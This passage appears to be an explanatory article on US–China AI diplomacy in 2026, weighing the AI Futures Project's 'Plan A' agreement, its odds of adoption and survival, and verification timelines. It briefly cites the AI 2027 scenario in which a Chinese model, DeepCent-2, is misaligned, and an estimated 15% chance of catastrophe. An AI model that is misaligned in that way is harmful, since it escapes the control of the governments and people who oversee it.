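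Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's individual authors give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement, once adopted, would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combining these figures gives about a 2–8% chance that governments adopt the deal and it survives ten years without serious impairment. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)", which may be higher because it covers more outcomes. Even with the plan in place, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to making everyone play Russian roulette, but recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

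### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Real diplomacy has begun, but on a much smaller scale. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. In September, at the White House, they agreed on a channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

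In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The dialogue was to advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. That month he said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

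None of these steps limits what anyone may train. Neither country has agreed to declare its chips, admit inspectors or accept a shared ceiling. They are also moving away from the joint control of the world's chip supply that *AI 2040* describes. In November, Washington was closing off Chinese companies' access to chips abroad, and Beijing was still keeping American chips out.

The talks partly fit the gradual approach that Friedman prefers to a grand bargain. He would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections. The steps he thinks worthwhile include hotlines, common tests for particular catastrophic abilities, human control over nuclear weapons and some access to declared civilian datacentres. Common tests would be especially useful because two countries can't agree on a capability ceiling until they agree on how to measure capability. An alert channel might also help. In *AI 2027*,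 the Chinese suspect a trick when American diplomats tell them that DeepCent-2 is misaligned. They might take such a warning more seriously if it came through a channel that had already carried several true ones.

There may not be time for a gradual approach. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If the two governments had started paying for verification equipment straight after Shenzhen, it would have been ready between late 2027 and late 2028, assuming it took the one to two years that *Introducing Plan A* suggests. The governments would still have had to install the equipment and find the chips. The next Trump–Xi meeting was due in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
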